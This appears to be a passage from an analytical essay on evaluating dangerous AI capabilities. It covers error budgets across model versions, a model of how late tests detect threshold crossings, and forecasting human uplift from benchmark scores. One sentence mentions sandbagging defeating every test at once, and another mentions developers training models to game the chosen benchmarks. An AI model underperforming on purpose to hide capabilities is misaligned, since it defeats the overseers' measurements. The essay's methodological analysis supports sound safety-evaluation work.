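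Instead of dividing the budget by version number, a developer could reserve a larger share for a version whose new safeguards must be shown to work, or use the budget only for major versions. In the second case, it would fully test a strengthened form of each major version and let the margin cover minor updates, as long as screening showed that they stayed within it. Part of the budget would have to cover the chance that screening misses a large gain.

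A developer that replaces each version after a month may not need a joint limit. A mistake with one version may do limited harm, so a 5% limit for each could be acceptable. The argument for a joint limit is much stronger for open-weight models, because every version stays available and an attacker needs only the most dangerous one.

### How late would a developer notice?

Even with a strict error limit, a developer may not notice a dangerous capability until some time after it appears. Bova and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model to study how far tests lag behind an AI system's true level. In their model, the chance of noticing that the system has crossed a threshold depends on the total sensitivity of the tests between that threshold and the system's true level.

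In Bova and colleagues' examples, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the danger of new models rises by one level per time step. If the tests have a constant sensitivity of k per level, the estimated danger eventually settles about 1/k levels below the true danger. The sensitivities below reproduce the results that Bova and colleagues report.

| Sensitivity per level | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average lag if noticed |
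|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Almost 0% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 steps |

The last row shows how the average lag can mislead. Testing at high levels of danger is much weaker in this row, so the chance of missing the crossing rises from 8% to 41%. But the average lag falls, because it leaves out missed crossings, and the tests caught most of the others early. A developer should therefore report the chance of a miss along with the lag.

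If evaluators instead focus on the most severe dangers and neglect the levels just past the threshold, the average lag grows by about one step. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting effort between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers.

The model assumes that testing keeps pace with capability, but real evaluations take place at intervals. Suppose a developer tests every T months, and each test has an independent chance d of noticing a model over the threshold. On average, the crossing happens halfway between two tests, so the average lag is

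**T × (1/d − 1/2)**

If tests run every three months and each has a 50% chance of detecting a change, the average lag before detection is 4.5 months. With tests every six months that each have a 90% chance, it is 3.7 months. This supports Anthropic's decision in 2024 to move from a three-month to a six-month schedule, which it made on the grounds that frequent deadlines left teams too little time for thorough tests. Quarterly tests would each need about a 58% chance of detecting the change to match the six-month schedule's average lag.

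Bova and colleagues assume, in the main version of their model, that a test that has missed a danger will miss it again if repeated unchanged. Evaluators then learn more only from new tests or tests at higher levels. This assumption probably holds for rerunning the same multiple-choice questions, but repeating an agent task with a better scaffold may reveal what the first attempt missed.

Several of the other assumptions are weaker. Bova and colleagues put all dangers on one scale, but a model may be expert at hacking and poor at laboratory work, so each area needs its own scale and threshold. Progress also comes in jumps, so one new model may go from below the threshold to far above it. A jump makes the crossing easier to detect, but it also makes the first dangerous model much more dangerous. The formula also treats misses at different levels as independent, although sandbagging could defeat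 every test at once.

Nobody has measured the sensitivities, which is the largest gap. Bova and colleagues chose theirs for illustration and say that real values are hard to obtain. Evaluators could estimate them with positive controls at several levels of capability. Until they do, the model is useful for comparing testing strategies, but its lags, which are measured in time steps, can't be converted into months for a real developer.

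### Forecasting uplift between trials

Trials with people take too long to repeat for every version. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to forecast uplift from benchmark scores:

**U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ**

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from earlier trials. The developer would forecast U for every new version and run a full trial only as a spot check or when the forecast passes a preset limit. Each kind of danger would have its own benchmarks. A biology forecast might combine graduate-level biology questions with an instruction-following test, while a cybersecurity forecast might use coding and hacking tests.

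The formula gives a ratio of zero for a model that scores zero on everything. A useless model should have a ratio of 1, because people would do as well with it as without it. Adding a constant term, or forecasting the logarithm of U, would fix this.

The shortage of data is harder to fix. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations, but four give no uplift ratio, and the other five give only nine ratios between them, from several different tasks. Results for one model can also differ between trials. On a task of planning how to acquire biological weapons, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 2.1 in the report on its own release and 1.5 in the report on its successors. A benchmark score can't explain that difference, because the model was the same.

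A virus-reconstruction task gave uplift ratios of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. If these models had scored 40%, 50% and 60% on a suitable benchmark, and a new model scored 70%, a straight line fitted to the three points would forecast a ratio of about 2.4 for the new model. Even without the uncertainty in the three ratios, the 95% prediction interval would run from below zero, which is impossible, to 5.7. The forecast therefore couldn't rule out the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of a safety concern.

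More trials would narrow the interval, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes could pool data from several developers and run shared forecasting models. But the method also assumes that the relationship between benchmarks and uplift stays the same from one generation to the next. Each new frontier model is likely to score higher than the models used to make the forecast, so developers would be extrapolating when accuracy mattered most. Once scores approach 100%, they can barely rise further, even if uplift keeps growing. Developers could also weaken the relationship by training their models to do well on the chosen benchmarks.

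A formula's accuracy can also depend on the type of task used to fit it. Novices with mid-2025 models did no better than the control group on the main outcome of the Active Site laboratory trial, while novices in the computer-based study were more than three times as accurate with AI as without it. A formula fitted to computer-based tasks could therefore have greatly overestimated uplift in the laboratory. A formula fitted to the laboratory results could underestimate later uplift there, once models stop making the mistakes that held the laboratory novices back.

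Developers can still use such forecasts to decide when to run a trial, if they act on the upper end of the prediction interval rather than the central forecast. With only three earlier results, following that rule would mean running a trial almost every time. Developers could test the forecasting method by publishing a forecast before each new trial and counting how often the result falls within the interval.
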